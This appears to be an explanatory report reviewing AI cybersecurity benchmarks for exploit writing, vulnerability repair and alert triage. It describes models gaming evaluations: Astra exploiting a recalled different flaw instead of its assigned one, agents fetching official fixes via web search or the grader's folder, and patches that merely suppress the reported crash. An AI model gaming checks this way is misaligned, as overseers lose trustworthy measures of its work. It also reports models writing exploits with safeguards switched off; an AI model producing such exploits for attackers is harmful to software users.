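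Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two out of three runs on the 18 flaws it fully exploited. A second set of runs, in which the harness prompted the model when it stalled or stopped early, brought its total to 21 of 41 flaws (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026). Without this prompting, at $204 a run and three runs per flaw, each fully exploited flaw cost about $1,400, counting unsuccessful runs.

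### What 100% means

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many output tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 78.5% for Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

These percentages include partial progress on each flaw, so they are not the share of flaws exploited. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model has five attempts at each flaw and is scored on the share of 16 checks it passes in any of them. If any attempt runs the model's own code, the flaw earns full marks. A model that passed all but the two final-stage checks on every flaw would score 87.5% without completing an exploit. A full score on a flaw always includes running code, so Astra, at 100%, must have done so in all 41 tasks.

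This is a large advance on the 18 that Mythos Preview managed in May, even allowing for the two additional attempts. It shows that Astra, given a known flaw and its patch, could break through the protections of V8, one of the most carefully defended pieces of software in everyday use. But phones, Windows machines and industrial controllers have different protections, and an exploit for V8 does not carry over to them. Astra also attacked V8 running by itself, while in a full browser V8 would be only one part of the target.

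Lee and Brumley's grader runs each submission in three rounds, each with a different memory layout, and credits a stage only if the submission passes all three. An accepted exploit is therefore fairly dependable on the version tested. The agent that produced it may be less dependable, since it could crash its copy of V8 any number of times while developing the exploit and needed only one success in five attempts. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get just one try at a real target. A failed try could also alert defenders, which ExploitBench does not include.

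OpenAI suspects the 100% result is inflated because the 41 flaws are public and Astra may have seen them, or write-ups of them, during training. According to the system card, in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been assigned, recalled a different published V8 flaw, and used that one to run its code. ExploitGym's rules would have disqualified this run.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* calls ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym because more protections are turned on, yet Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Memory could account for part of this gap. So could the choice of flaws, since Cheng and colleagues say that ExploitBench's 41 flaws come from a public tracker of V8 exploits, while ExploitGym draws many of its flaws from automated crash reports and some of these may not be exploitable.

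### Twenty newer vulnerabilities

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test, designed to reduce the effect of memorization. It uses 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, and all of them postdate Astra's training data. The agent must exploit each specified flaw in V8 and in official releases of Chrome for Linux.

Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for a run at similar settings that hit fewer limits. The fairer comparison is probably 39.0% with 11.5%, a ratio of about 3.4. On the original ExploitBench, Astra's score was only 1.3 times Sol's, because scores were too close to the maximum to show the full difference between the models.

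The 100% and 39% scores aren't directly comparable, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much of Astra's performance came from memory. The original score gives partial credit and takes the best of five attempts. The new one appears to count only complete exploits, and since 39% of 20 is 7.8, it must be an average, most likely over repeated attempts. Astra could therefore have exploited more than eight of the flaws at least once. The new targets also include Chrome itself, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a complete exploit under the test's conditions. The second test does show that Astra can write exploits for flaws it has never read about, though it fails more often than it succeeds.

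During this test, Astra also discovered two zero-day vulnerabilities and used them in its exploits. This is further evidence that memorisation does not fully explain its results, although it complicates a test meant to measure exploitation of known flaws.

As it did for ExploitGym, OpenAI ran these tests on Astra without production safeguards. The version that most customers received at launch refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit.

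### From a published patch to an exploit

ExploitBench's prepared material includes a plain description of the flaw. An attacker who wants to use a one-day vulnerability often has only the patch and must work out the flaw from it. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested this for Anthropic on two products.

For the first target, Firefox, the agent received 18 security patches for the browser's JavaScript engine, one at a time. With each patch it got the severity rating, the name of the affected component, and builds from before and after the fix, but it had neither the advisory nor internet access. Mythos Preview produced a PoC for 14 of the 18 flaws and a working exploit for 8. Its first exploit took just under an hour, and all 8 took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model that Anthropic tested with its safeguards off,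 produced 11 PoCs but only 2 exploits.

The second was the Windows kernel, for which Microsoft does not publish the source code. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 vulnerabilities patched in January and February 2026, after the training cutoff of every model in the study. The agent had the compiled files from before and after each patch, a partial reconstruction of the source, and Microsoft's brief advisory. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws and gained full control through 8. Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and no complete exploit. Mythos Preview's exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

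Eight of 18 is 44% (95% confidence interval 25% to 66%), and eight of 21 is 38% (21% to 59%). The intervals are wide because there are so few cases. Even the low ends are alarming, because an attacker can choose which flaw to use. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to attract exploits. Mythos Preview produced a PoC for 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated "unlikely". Security teams that use these ratings to decide which flaws can wait may need to reconsider.

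Speed matters because patches take time to reach users. For the Firefox flaws, a median of 19 days passed between the fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and the release of the corrected browser. Xiao and colleagues cite Microsoft's Autopatch service as a fairly fast example for Windows. It takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a customer's devices and forces a restart on day 11. An exploit that takes hours to write would be ready well before the end of either period.

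Xiao and colleagues state that writing the exploit is only one step in a real campaign. An attacker must also find suitable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which the study tests. The test setups also leave out some of the work of an attack. The Windows exploits start from an ordinary user account on the machine, so an attacker would already need access to it. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, not the full browser.

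The study's conclusion that one person with no specialised expertise could now turn a month of patches into exploits seems a little too strong. Anthropic's specialists built the harness, prepared the comparisons between old and new code, and switched off the safeguards. A novice would have to do all of this or find someone who already had. The narrower claim that exploit writing no longer takes weeks of an expert's time has much better support.

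OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber suggest that the same work is possible on a far larger scale. Bot Mutiny reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 exploits in the same harness. GPT-6 Cyber's success rate of 55% covers only flaws it had already reproduced, and would be lower if it included those it tried and failed to reproduce. Still, 948 is many more exploits than a team of human specialists could write in a comparable time.

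### When nobody supplies the flaw

In all of these tests, someone else had already found the flaw. OpenAI also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel without giving it a flaw to start from. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 subagents and access the web.

Astra found several zero-day vulnerabilities in the browser and combined them into a complete exploit in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted its exploit to the official stable version in another 12 hours. It also exploited the kernel to go from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI withholds the names and configurations of both products because some users may not have updated yet. This is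 sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how difficult the targets were. Nor can outsiders estimate a success rate from the two successes, since OpenAI does not present them as a sample.

Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems for security risks, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one success in which Astra found a new flaw in a widely used open-source database and ran its own code with the database server's privileges.

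The two evaluations do not quite agree on the hardest targets. OpenAI reports a complete exploit against the stable release of a hardened browser. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven most difficult challenges. Differences in targets, time and number of subagents could explain this, as could different definitions of "fully hardened". Astra can evidently break some well-protected software without being told where to look, but it is unclear how often it would succeed against a fully protected product chosen by someone else.

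## Writing security patches and checking that they are correct

Patches are harder to grade than exploits, which can be shown to work by capturing a secret string. A patch has to stop every input that would trigger the flaw without changing the rest of the program's behaviour, and no finite set of tests can establish that. Repair scores therefore depend heavily on what the graders test. In one benchmark from September 2026, the same agent passed 97% of tasks under a lenient check and 59% under a strict one.

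### One repair task, step by step

In the study by Le and colleagues, the agent starts with the source code of a real project, at a version that still has the bug. It also receives a description of the bug, usually the original bug report or security advisory, and for C and C++ programs a trace of the crash. Some experiments add the PoC or the commands for building and testing the project. The agent can read and edit files, run commands, compile the program and write its own tests, but it has no internet access. It has 30 minutes and up to 500 turns, and it returns the edited source code.

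A separate program then applies the four checks in order: the build, the PoC, the existing tests and the developer's test. It runs the PoC ten times because some crashes are intermittent. Le and colleagues kept a bug in their dataset only if the developers' own fix passed all four checks.

The two patches for PHP's `range()` both stop the crash and pass the older tests, so only the last check separates them. The function builds a list of values between two endpoints, and it must check whether both endpoints are strings. To do this, the faulty code added the numeric codes that PHP uses internally for their types. Some other pairs, such as a decimal number and an array, give the same total as two strings. PHP then treated a non-string value as a string and crashed.

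The developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. The alternative patch keeps the sum and raises an error just before the dangerous step if either value is not a string. For a call such as `range(9.9, '0')`, PHP should convert the string to a number and return a numeric list. The developers' patch does this, but the alternative raises an error, which would break any website that relies on such calls. The developers' test makes this exact call and compares the result with the expected list.

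### How much of the diagnosis the agent receives

Benchmarks differ in how much the agent must do to find and understand the flaw. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) leaves very little of this work to the agent. It contains 1,000 CVEs in Python, JavaScript and Go, with runnable tests for 230 of them. In the main setting, the model receives the vulnerable function, a description of the flaw, and an example of how developers fixed a similar flaw. It has one attempt, and its patch must stop the PoC and pass the project's tests of the affected code.

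The best system, the open-source programming agent SWE-agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 53 of the 230 flaws (23.0%). The same model without an agent repaired 52, at an average cost of about $0.02 per flaw, compared with $1.13 with the agent. The models had different strengths. Of the 98 flaws that at least one model repaired, only five were repaired by every model.

Newer agents have beaten those scores. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 169 of the same flaws, giving them the location of the vulnerable function but no description or PoC. A single agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired 57.4%, and the full system repaired 71.6%. In the full system, three agents separately study the code's structure, the developers' intentions and the program's running behaviour, and further agents combine the resulting patches. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the single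 agent repaired 32.5% and the full system 39.6%. The flaws date from 2015 to 2025, so the models may have remembered some published fixes, but the older models could have done so too. Memory alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 23% to 72% when the newer agents had less information.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses flaws from after the period that CyberGym covers. It has 60 PoC tasks that give no description of the flaw, and 56 repair tasks in which the agent gets the code, the PoC and the crash report. A patch must stop the PoC and behave like the maintainers' fixed version on hidden inputs. On 5 November 2026, a model listed as Wonder led with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%.

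These figures combine both kinds of task and count refusals as failures, so they can be a poor guide to how well a model repairs code. GPT-6 Astra came fourth from bottom with 41.07%. If the two kinds of task have equal weight, a model would get this score by passing 46 of the 56 repair tasks (82%) and none of the PoC tasks. Other combinations would give the same total, but Astra spent only about four minutes per task, which suggests it often refused. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4%, and a version marked "CVP", presumably with fewer restrictions, scored 74.6%.

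In all of these repair tasks, someone else has already found the flaw. In *ZeroDayBench*, Lau, Sloot and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find flaws as well as patch them. The researchers put 22 new critical flaws into open-source projects and gave the agents five different levels of information. After testing GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1, they concluded that leading models could not yet solve the tasks autonomously.

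By November 2026 that conclusion was out of date. For *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) inserted new flaws into real open-source projects to make 250 tasks. The tasks cover 185 kinds of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of the mistakes that make software vulnerable. The agent gets the code and a description of the system and the threats it faces, but it is not told what the weakness is, where it is, or how many places need repair. It has an hour to write a patch that blocks the researchers' exploits and still passes the project's functionality tests. The table shows six of the eleven systems tested.

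| System | Success rate, single attempt | Tasks passed in at least one of four attempts | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

Finding and repairing an undisclosed flaw two times out of three is a strong result, and the DeepSeek figure suggests that routine audits could be very cheap. The four-attempt column is less useful to a defender, who would have to choose between four patches without the benchmark's tests to identify one that works. For unattended work, the number of tasks that an agent passes every time may matter more. GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks (55%) and Claude Opus 5.5 on 132 (53%).

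CWE-bench also covers flaws that do not cause crashes. The best agent passed 60% of attempts on authentication and login sessions and 80% on cryptography and secrets, areas that benchmarks built from crashes do not test. Every CWE-bench task contains a flaw, as in the exploitation benchmarks, so the results cannot show how often an agent would make needless or harmful changes to sound code.

### Stopping the crash without repairing the cause

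Programs often crash some distance from the mistake responsible. *PatchBench* gives an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language that compiles a program into simpler instructions and executes them. A mistake in the compiler caused it to prepare some arguments in the wrong form, and mruby crashed later, when another part of it read them. The developers corrected the compiler, but an agent instead added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported crash, but other functions that read arguments in a similar way could still fail. Some programs could also use the wrong arguments without crashing and produce wrong results.

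A grader that reruns only the original PoC accepts both patches. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) graded repairs this way. BountyBench's Patch scores of up to 90% also relied on a single known exploit and functional checks. In 92 of SEC-bench's 300 tasks, the developers fixed the bug outside the functions named in the crash trace. On those tasks, 64% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function in the trace and still stopped the PoC.

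In all 213 PatchBench tasks, the proper repair lies outside the crash trace, which makes them difficult. The researchers moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code so that an agent could not just reproduce the published fix. They generated two sets of inputs for grading. One set triggers the same flaw in different ways, and a correct patch must stop all of those crashes. The other set is harmless, and the patched program must give the same output on it as a correctly repaired program. The patched program must also pass the project's own tests. The table gives results for five of the 11 agents.

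| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Stops related crashes too | Preserves behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |

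The lenient check changes the ranking as well as the scores. GPT-5 stopped far more PoCs than Gemini 3.5 Flash but produced slightly fewer correct patches. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only increased Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%.

Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the PoC but failed the stricter checks. In 41 of them, it added a narrow check near the crash that other inputs could bypass. Other failed patches, from Codex and the other agents, corrected the wrong part of the program, rejected valid input, or deleted the feature that contained the flaw. One agent stopped an overflow in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, by removing the entire block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

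The 59% applies to a deliberately hard selection of flaws, and agents would presumably do better on an ordinary mix. But the researchers reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% of Codex's left the cause partly unrepaired. Counting those as failures would lower its score to about 55%.

Meta (2025) had already tried to go beyond the single PoC with AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 flaws found by fuzzing. Repair was at an early stage then. Meta's announcement cites a Google project that had fixed 15% of the crashes in a private dataset. AutoPatchBench tests patches with additional inputs from fuzzing and compares the internal state of functions with that in the developers' version. PatchBench criticises both methods because general fuzzing seldom finds new ways to trigger a particular flaw, and two correct programs can differ internally while giving the same output.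 PatchBench's own data support the first criticism well. Fuzzing aimed at the flaw found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with 4 for general fuzzing.

### The 112-bug study

Le and colleagues built their dataset to study how grading affects scores, not to produce another ranking of models. It contains 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects, with 25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. For their main comparison, they ran three Claude models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, with build instructions but no PoC. They reported the percentages, and the counts are calculated from those percentages.

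| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed existing tests | Passed developer's test | Stopped the PoC but failed developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (77.7%) | 109 (97.3%) | 49 (43.8%) | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 106 (94.6%) | 54 (48.2%) | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 106 (94.6%) | 68 (60.7%) | 33 |

Checking with the PoC alone would have accepted all 101 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash, but 33 of them (32.7%, 95% confidence interval 24% to 42%) failed the developer's test.

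The existing tests would have caught few of these failures. At least 94.6% of each model's patches passed the existing tests, including most of those that failed the developer's test. Other benchmarks that use existing tests as their strictest check may therefore overstate how many patches are correct. In the study by Tran and colleagues, only one of the DeepSeek system's 169 patches stopped the PoC and then failed the project's tests, but the tests may have missed most of the patches that broke something.

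In Le and colleagues' results, the rate at which models stopped PoCs rose by 12.5 percentage points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the rate at which they passed developers' tests rose by 17. The gap between the two rates is large and has narrowed slowly, from 34 points to 29. Le and colleagues conclude that models have improved much faster at stopping PoCs than at satisfying developers' tests, but this is true only in the sense that PoC failures fell by a larger proportion, from 25 to 11, while developers'-test failures fell from 63 to 44. Newer models than Opus 4.7 would probably score higher on these bugs, but PatchBench found an even larger gap with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on its harder tasks.

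**Build instructions.** The researchers ran Sonnet 4.0 on all 112 bugs with and without the commands for building and testing each project. With the commands, the PoC rate rose from 72% to 92% for C and C++ and from 80% to 84% for Rust, but fell from 73% to 69% for Go. Nearly all Go and Rust projects use their language's standard commands, which an agent can guess, while the commands for C and C++ projects vary widely. The 20-point rise for C and C++ amounts to five more bugs in a single run, so its exact size is uncertain. The developer's-test rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.8% overall. The instructions made it easier for the agent to check its own work, but apparently did little to help it understand what the developers wanted.

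For Go bugs, the PoC is a short readable program that calls the faulty function, and showing it to the agent raised the PoC rate from 69.4% to 95.2%. For C and C++ bugs, the PoC is usually a file of raw data or text, and showing it left the rate at 92%. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the agent can learn from each form. This is plausible, since a readable program shows which function is involved and what the caller expects, and the C and C++ agents already had a crash trace. But the C and C++ rate had almost no room to rise, because without seeing the PoC the agent had failed on only two of the 25 bugs. The two groups also differ in language and in the bugs themselves, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the PoC's form.

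For Go, showing the agent the PoC led to a net gain of 16 bugs on the weaker PoC check but only four on the developer's test. Seeing the failing example evidently makes it easier for an agent to write a patch that passes it, but that patch is not necessarily the right repair.

### Leaked answers and wrongly failed patches

Le and colleagues also describe five incidents, from runs of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, in which the test set-up distorted the result. In three of them the agent could see the answer:

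- With web search switched on, the agent looked up a bug in a Go compression library, fetched the official fix, and followed the same approach.
- In another project, the container still held the full record of past and later changes. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue, so the agent searched the record and found a change with the same solution.
- An early version of the researchers' own harness let the agent read the folder with the grading files. The official patch for a PHP bug was among them, and the agent's edits matched it exactly.

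Scores that agents obtained by looking up the official fix are weak evidence of how they would handle a new flaw, which has no official fix to find. Looking up the fix was not necessarily improper, since a human developer asked to repair a recurring bug would also look at how the project had handled it before.

The other two incidents worked against the agent. In one, Claude Code called a second, smaller model to check the safety of each command, and the researchers' network settings did not allow for this. Each command therefore waited about two minutes before running, and agents working on large projects could run out of time. In the other, the agent correctly repaired a Go web framework and added its own tests. The developer's test changed the same file, so the grader could not insert it and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run and penalise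 agents for writing tests, which is good practice. The researchers' harness now restores the affected test files before adding the developer's test.

These problems are probably widespread. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets used for repair research, including five designed for agents or widely used to test them. None of those five addressed all nine factors the researchers had identified, and none of the 13 blocked internet access at the network level. Some, including SEC-bench, left the full record of changes in the container.

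*PatchBench* found that 22% of the SEC-bench patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol were nearly identical to the developers' originals. When the same model received only the relevant code and no tools, the figure was 8%. The researchers suggest that the fuller context helps agents recall fixes from their training data. If they ran SEC-bench with its record of changes in place, some agents may instead have found the fix there. Some patches would also match without any copying, because many flaws have one obvious repair, such as adding a missing length check, and an agent that sees more of the project is more likely to find it. The 22% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of copying from memory.

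### When a correct patch fails the developer's test

A developer's test may expect a particular error message where another would do, or require the program to correct a bad value when rejecting it would be equally safe. Some of the 33 Opus 4.7 patches that failed may therefore have been acceptable. Le and colleagues recognise that developers' tests can be too narrow, but do not report how many of the 33 failed for this reason. If half did, the model's true success rate would be about 75% instead of 60.7%.

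*I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the same problem in a repair benchmark that is also called CVE-Bench but is unrelated to the one for attacks on web applications. Five of the repair benchmark's security tests had rejected valid fixes. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points and left the ranking unchanged.

PatchBench, by contrast, examined all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs and judged every one to be a genuine failure. This supports its method, which compares the program's final output and does not require any particular design. It does not show whether developers' tests, which different teams wrote for their own purposes, are as reliable.

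Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reduced the problem by reviewing their tests before using them. Panels of AI judges examined trial patches, and the researchers manually reviewed those on which the panel and the automatic test disagreed. They replaced tests that depended on the structure of the reference patch with tests of behaviour, and added checks to tests that had accepted incomplete repairs. This takes a lot of work, but it addresses both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches.

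An incomplete developer's test can also pass a bad patch. Le and colleagues call the rate at which patches pass the developer's test a lower bound on real patch quality, but this seems too strong, because it would be true only if every patch that passed were correct. The 7.1% of incomplete repairs that got through PatchBench's more extensive checks suggests that some are not.

### Patches without an official fix

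A newly discovered flaw has no official fix or developer's test to check a patch against, so *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) compares the patched program with the vulnerable original. The two should normally behave the same on inputs that don't trigger the flaw, and any difference there needs to be explained.

One example comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The original program crashed when a certain name led to a number outside the permitted range. One patch mistakenly reversed a condition, so the program rejected every name it had successfully read, including valid ones. This disabled the feature, yet the patch compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests.

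Sarker and Lahiri tested their method on 251 patches that changed behaviour in this way, along with 134 patches by developers. Conventional checks caught 6% of the behaviour-changing patches. Running both programs and comparing them caught 64%, and using a language model to propose inputs that might reveal a difference caught 79%. The method also flags some of the developers' patches, because developers sometimes change behaviour on purpose, for example to reject malformed input that the old program accepted. It can show a reviewer an input on which the two programs differ, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

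Another way to check a patch is to attack it. *P2Patch* (2026) reports tests on 101 CVEs in C, C++ and Java, in which an automated attacker looked for new ways to trigger flaws after a patch had passed its checks. The attacker succeeded in 41% of runs. Using each success to improve the patch raised coverage on one set of independent security checks from 78% to 85%. However, a failed attack does not prove that the patch is complete.

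Review by the project's maintainers could cover much of what these methods leave out. A maintainer can judge whether the repair is in the right part of the program, whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere, and whether users depend on behaviour that the patch would change. Maintainers also have to look after the code, so they may reasonably refuse a patch that works but is hard to understand. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), the system produced patches for 23 findings, and all 23 passed the PoC check, but the researchers state that this does not measure correctness or acceptance by maintainers. Only 11 of the 23 findings came from an independent project.

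The main difficulty with expert review is the labour it takes. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such review as usually reliable, but too labour-intensive for the number of flaws now waiting for repair. Experts also make mistakes. When Wei and colleagues had four security researchers reduce 1,000 developer-written patches to their essential changes, a second team of eight found that 103 of the results needed revision.

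Maintainers could review a random sample of a benchmark's patches without knowing which had passed the tests or which a model had written. Their reviews would give an estimate of how many good patches the tests reject and how many bad ones they accept. The manual checks in PatchBench and CWE-bench partly do this, but the benchmarks' own researchers carried them out and did not have to maintain the software afterwards. Records of patches that real projects have merged or later rolled back would provide another test, though maintainers do not choose at random which patches to consider.

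## Detecting intrusions and triaging alerts

Because patches often arrive late or not at all, some attackers will get in, and defenders have to detect them from the traces they leave in logs.

Tests of intrusion detection and alert triage differ most in how much evidence the model has to find for itself. The easiest tests include everything the model needs in the question, while the hardest provide a database of raw logs and no indication of where to look. Scores are generally lower when the model has to find more evidence, although the tests also differ in their models, data and scoring.

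### Questions about attacks

The simplest tests resemble written exams. CTIBench tests knowledge of threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), and CyberSOCEval covers threat intelligence and malware analysis. Flynt (2026) objects in *OrgForge-IT* that suites such as CyberSOCEval largely reduce an analyst's work to multiple-choice questions, so the model never has to extract evidence from raw logs. A good score on such questions shows that a model knows the subject, but not that it could find an intruder in real logs, which do not come with a list of possible answers.

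Tsegai and colleagues describe how an agent in ExCyTIn-Bench answers questions about an attack by querying tables of security logs. Having to search for the answers is closer to an analyst's job, but the agent still knows from each question that there is something to find and roughly what it is.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran a similar test using Boss of the SOC, a public exercise from the software company Splunk. Its first version has 31 scored questions about two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1%.

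These scores are hard to interpret because the exercise dates from 2017 and models may have seen its answers in training. When Kassianik and colleagues removed the logs and all the tools, Opus 4.8 still scored 50.0% of the points. Terra scored only 18.4%, so memorization probably explains much less of its result. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agents also received the answers to earlier questions, which gave them more guidance than they would have in an investigation from scratch.

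Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tried to make such questions less leading. Their benchmark, SIABench, contains 25 incidents with 229 questions, taken from platforms that train junior analysts. One original question was which address had carried out a port scan (a search for services that accept connections), which reveals that a scan took place. In the revised version, the model must first say whether there is any evidence of one. Of the 11 models they tested, recent ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than their predecessors, especially on complex tasks, but still had much room for improvement.

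### Alerts with the evidence attached

SIABench also contains 135 alert-triage cases. Each alert comes with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the agent has to interpret the evidence but does not have to decide where to look for it.

*AuditBench* has a similar triage task, in which the model gets an alert and the relevant system logs. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 scenarios, covering triage and three kinds of deeper investigation. The models tended to report many kinds of harmless activity as attacks. Judging by their explanations, they were often misled by unusual file or program names and large volumes of activity. They did better at recognising data theft, and when they correctly identified an attack, their explanations were usually accurate.

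Even with the evidence assembled, it can be hard to tell what an attacker achieved. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 216 extracts from simulated attacks, each combining related entries from system, application and network logs. The model must classify each extract as showing preparation, execution or a result, or as having too little evidence to decide. For example, an application log may show that a suspicious request arrived and that the server replied normally, but establishing that the server carried out the attacker's command requires a matching entry in the system log.

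The best of eight models labeled 44.4% of the extracts correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of its errors may matter little in practice, since an analyst who knows an attack is under way will investigate regardless of the label. But a model that cannot distinguish an attempted attack from a successful one is a poor guide to which alerts are urgent.

### An alert and nothing else

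In ALERT-BENCH, a triage test that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, the agent must find its own evidence. It gets only an alert and can search the surrounding logs by machine, user, address, time or alert type.

The researchers ran five common ways of organising an agent on the same 1,247 alerts, all with GPT-4.1. The simplest, Direct-Prompt, is the agent used earlier to illustrate precision and recall. The researchers then built their own system, AIDA. The table shows the errors of all six, with counts derived from the published rates where necessary.

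| Approach | How it decides | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | False alarms, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
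| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |
| AIDA | Separates investigation, challenge and final decision | 7 (3.1%) | 12 |

More computation did not help the five common approaches. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens as Direct-Prompt but missed far more attacks.

Tsegai and colleagues read the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns behind these errors. The clearest was that the agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless, when it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing or in the wrong period. When ReAct found no records, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Of the 602 attack alerts missed across the five approaches, 211 came from investigations that found no records.

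Self-review made the agent less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but turned 132 right ones into errors. In most of Self-Refine's reversals, the agent had no new evidence and was only reinterpreting what it had already read.

The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing alerts than before escalating them, although a wrong dismissal is usually the more serious mistake. Four of the five approaches found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. This comparison is weaker evidence than the other two, since most dismissed alerts were harmless and there may have been less to find.

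The five approaches often missed different attacks. Escalating an alert whenever any of them did would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but it would also have raised 143 false alarms.

### How AIDA works, and which part of it helps

AIDA divides the work among four roles. A language model plays three of them, and the fourth, the Executor, is ordinary software. The Strategist decides what to search for, and the Executor runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The Strategist then gives a verdict and cites its evidence. Next, the Adversary challenges the verdict. It sees the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the Strategist's mistakes. The Judge then makes the final decision or asks for another round of investigation, and it needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate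 one.

In one example, an employee's account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist flagged this as an apparent automated attack. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or connections from outside the company, and that mail programs often reconnect like this. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert. It overruled the Strategist 31 times in the whole test, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert.

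AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, while the best of the common approaches missed 40.4%. AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, somewhat more than the common approaches did, and cost about $0.11 an alert.

Dividing the work into roles seems to explain little of the drop in missed attacks. Tsegai and colleagues also ran parts of AIDA separately on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which were attacks. The Strategist alone caught 50 of the 54, as many as the full system. The other roles helped by reducing false alarms from five to one.

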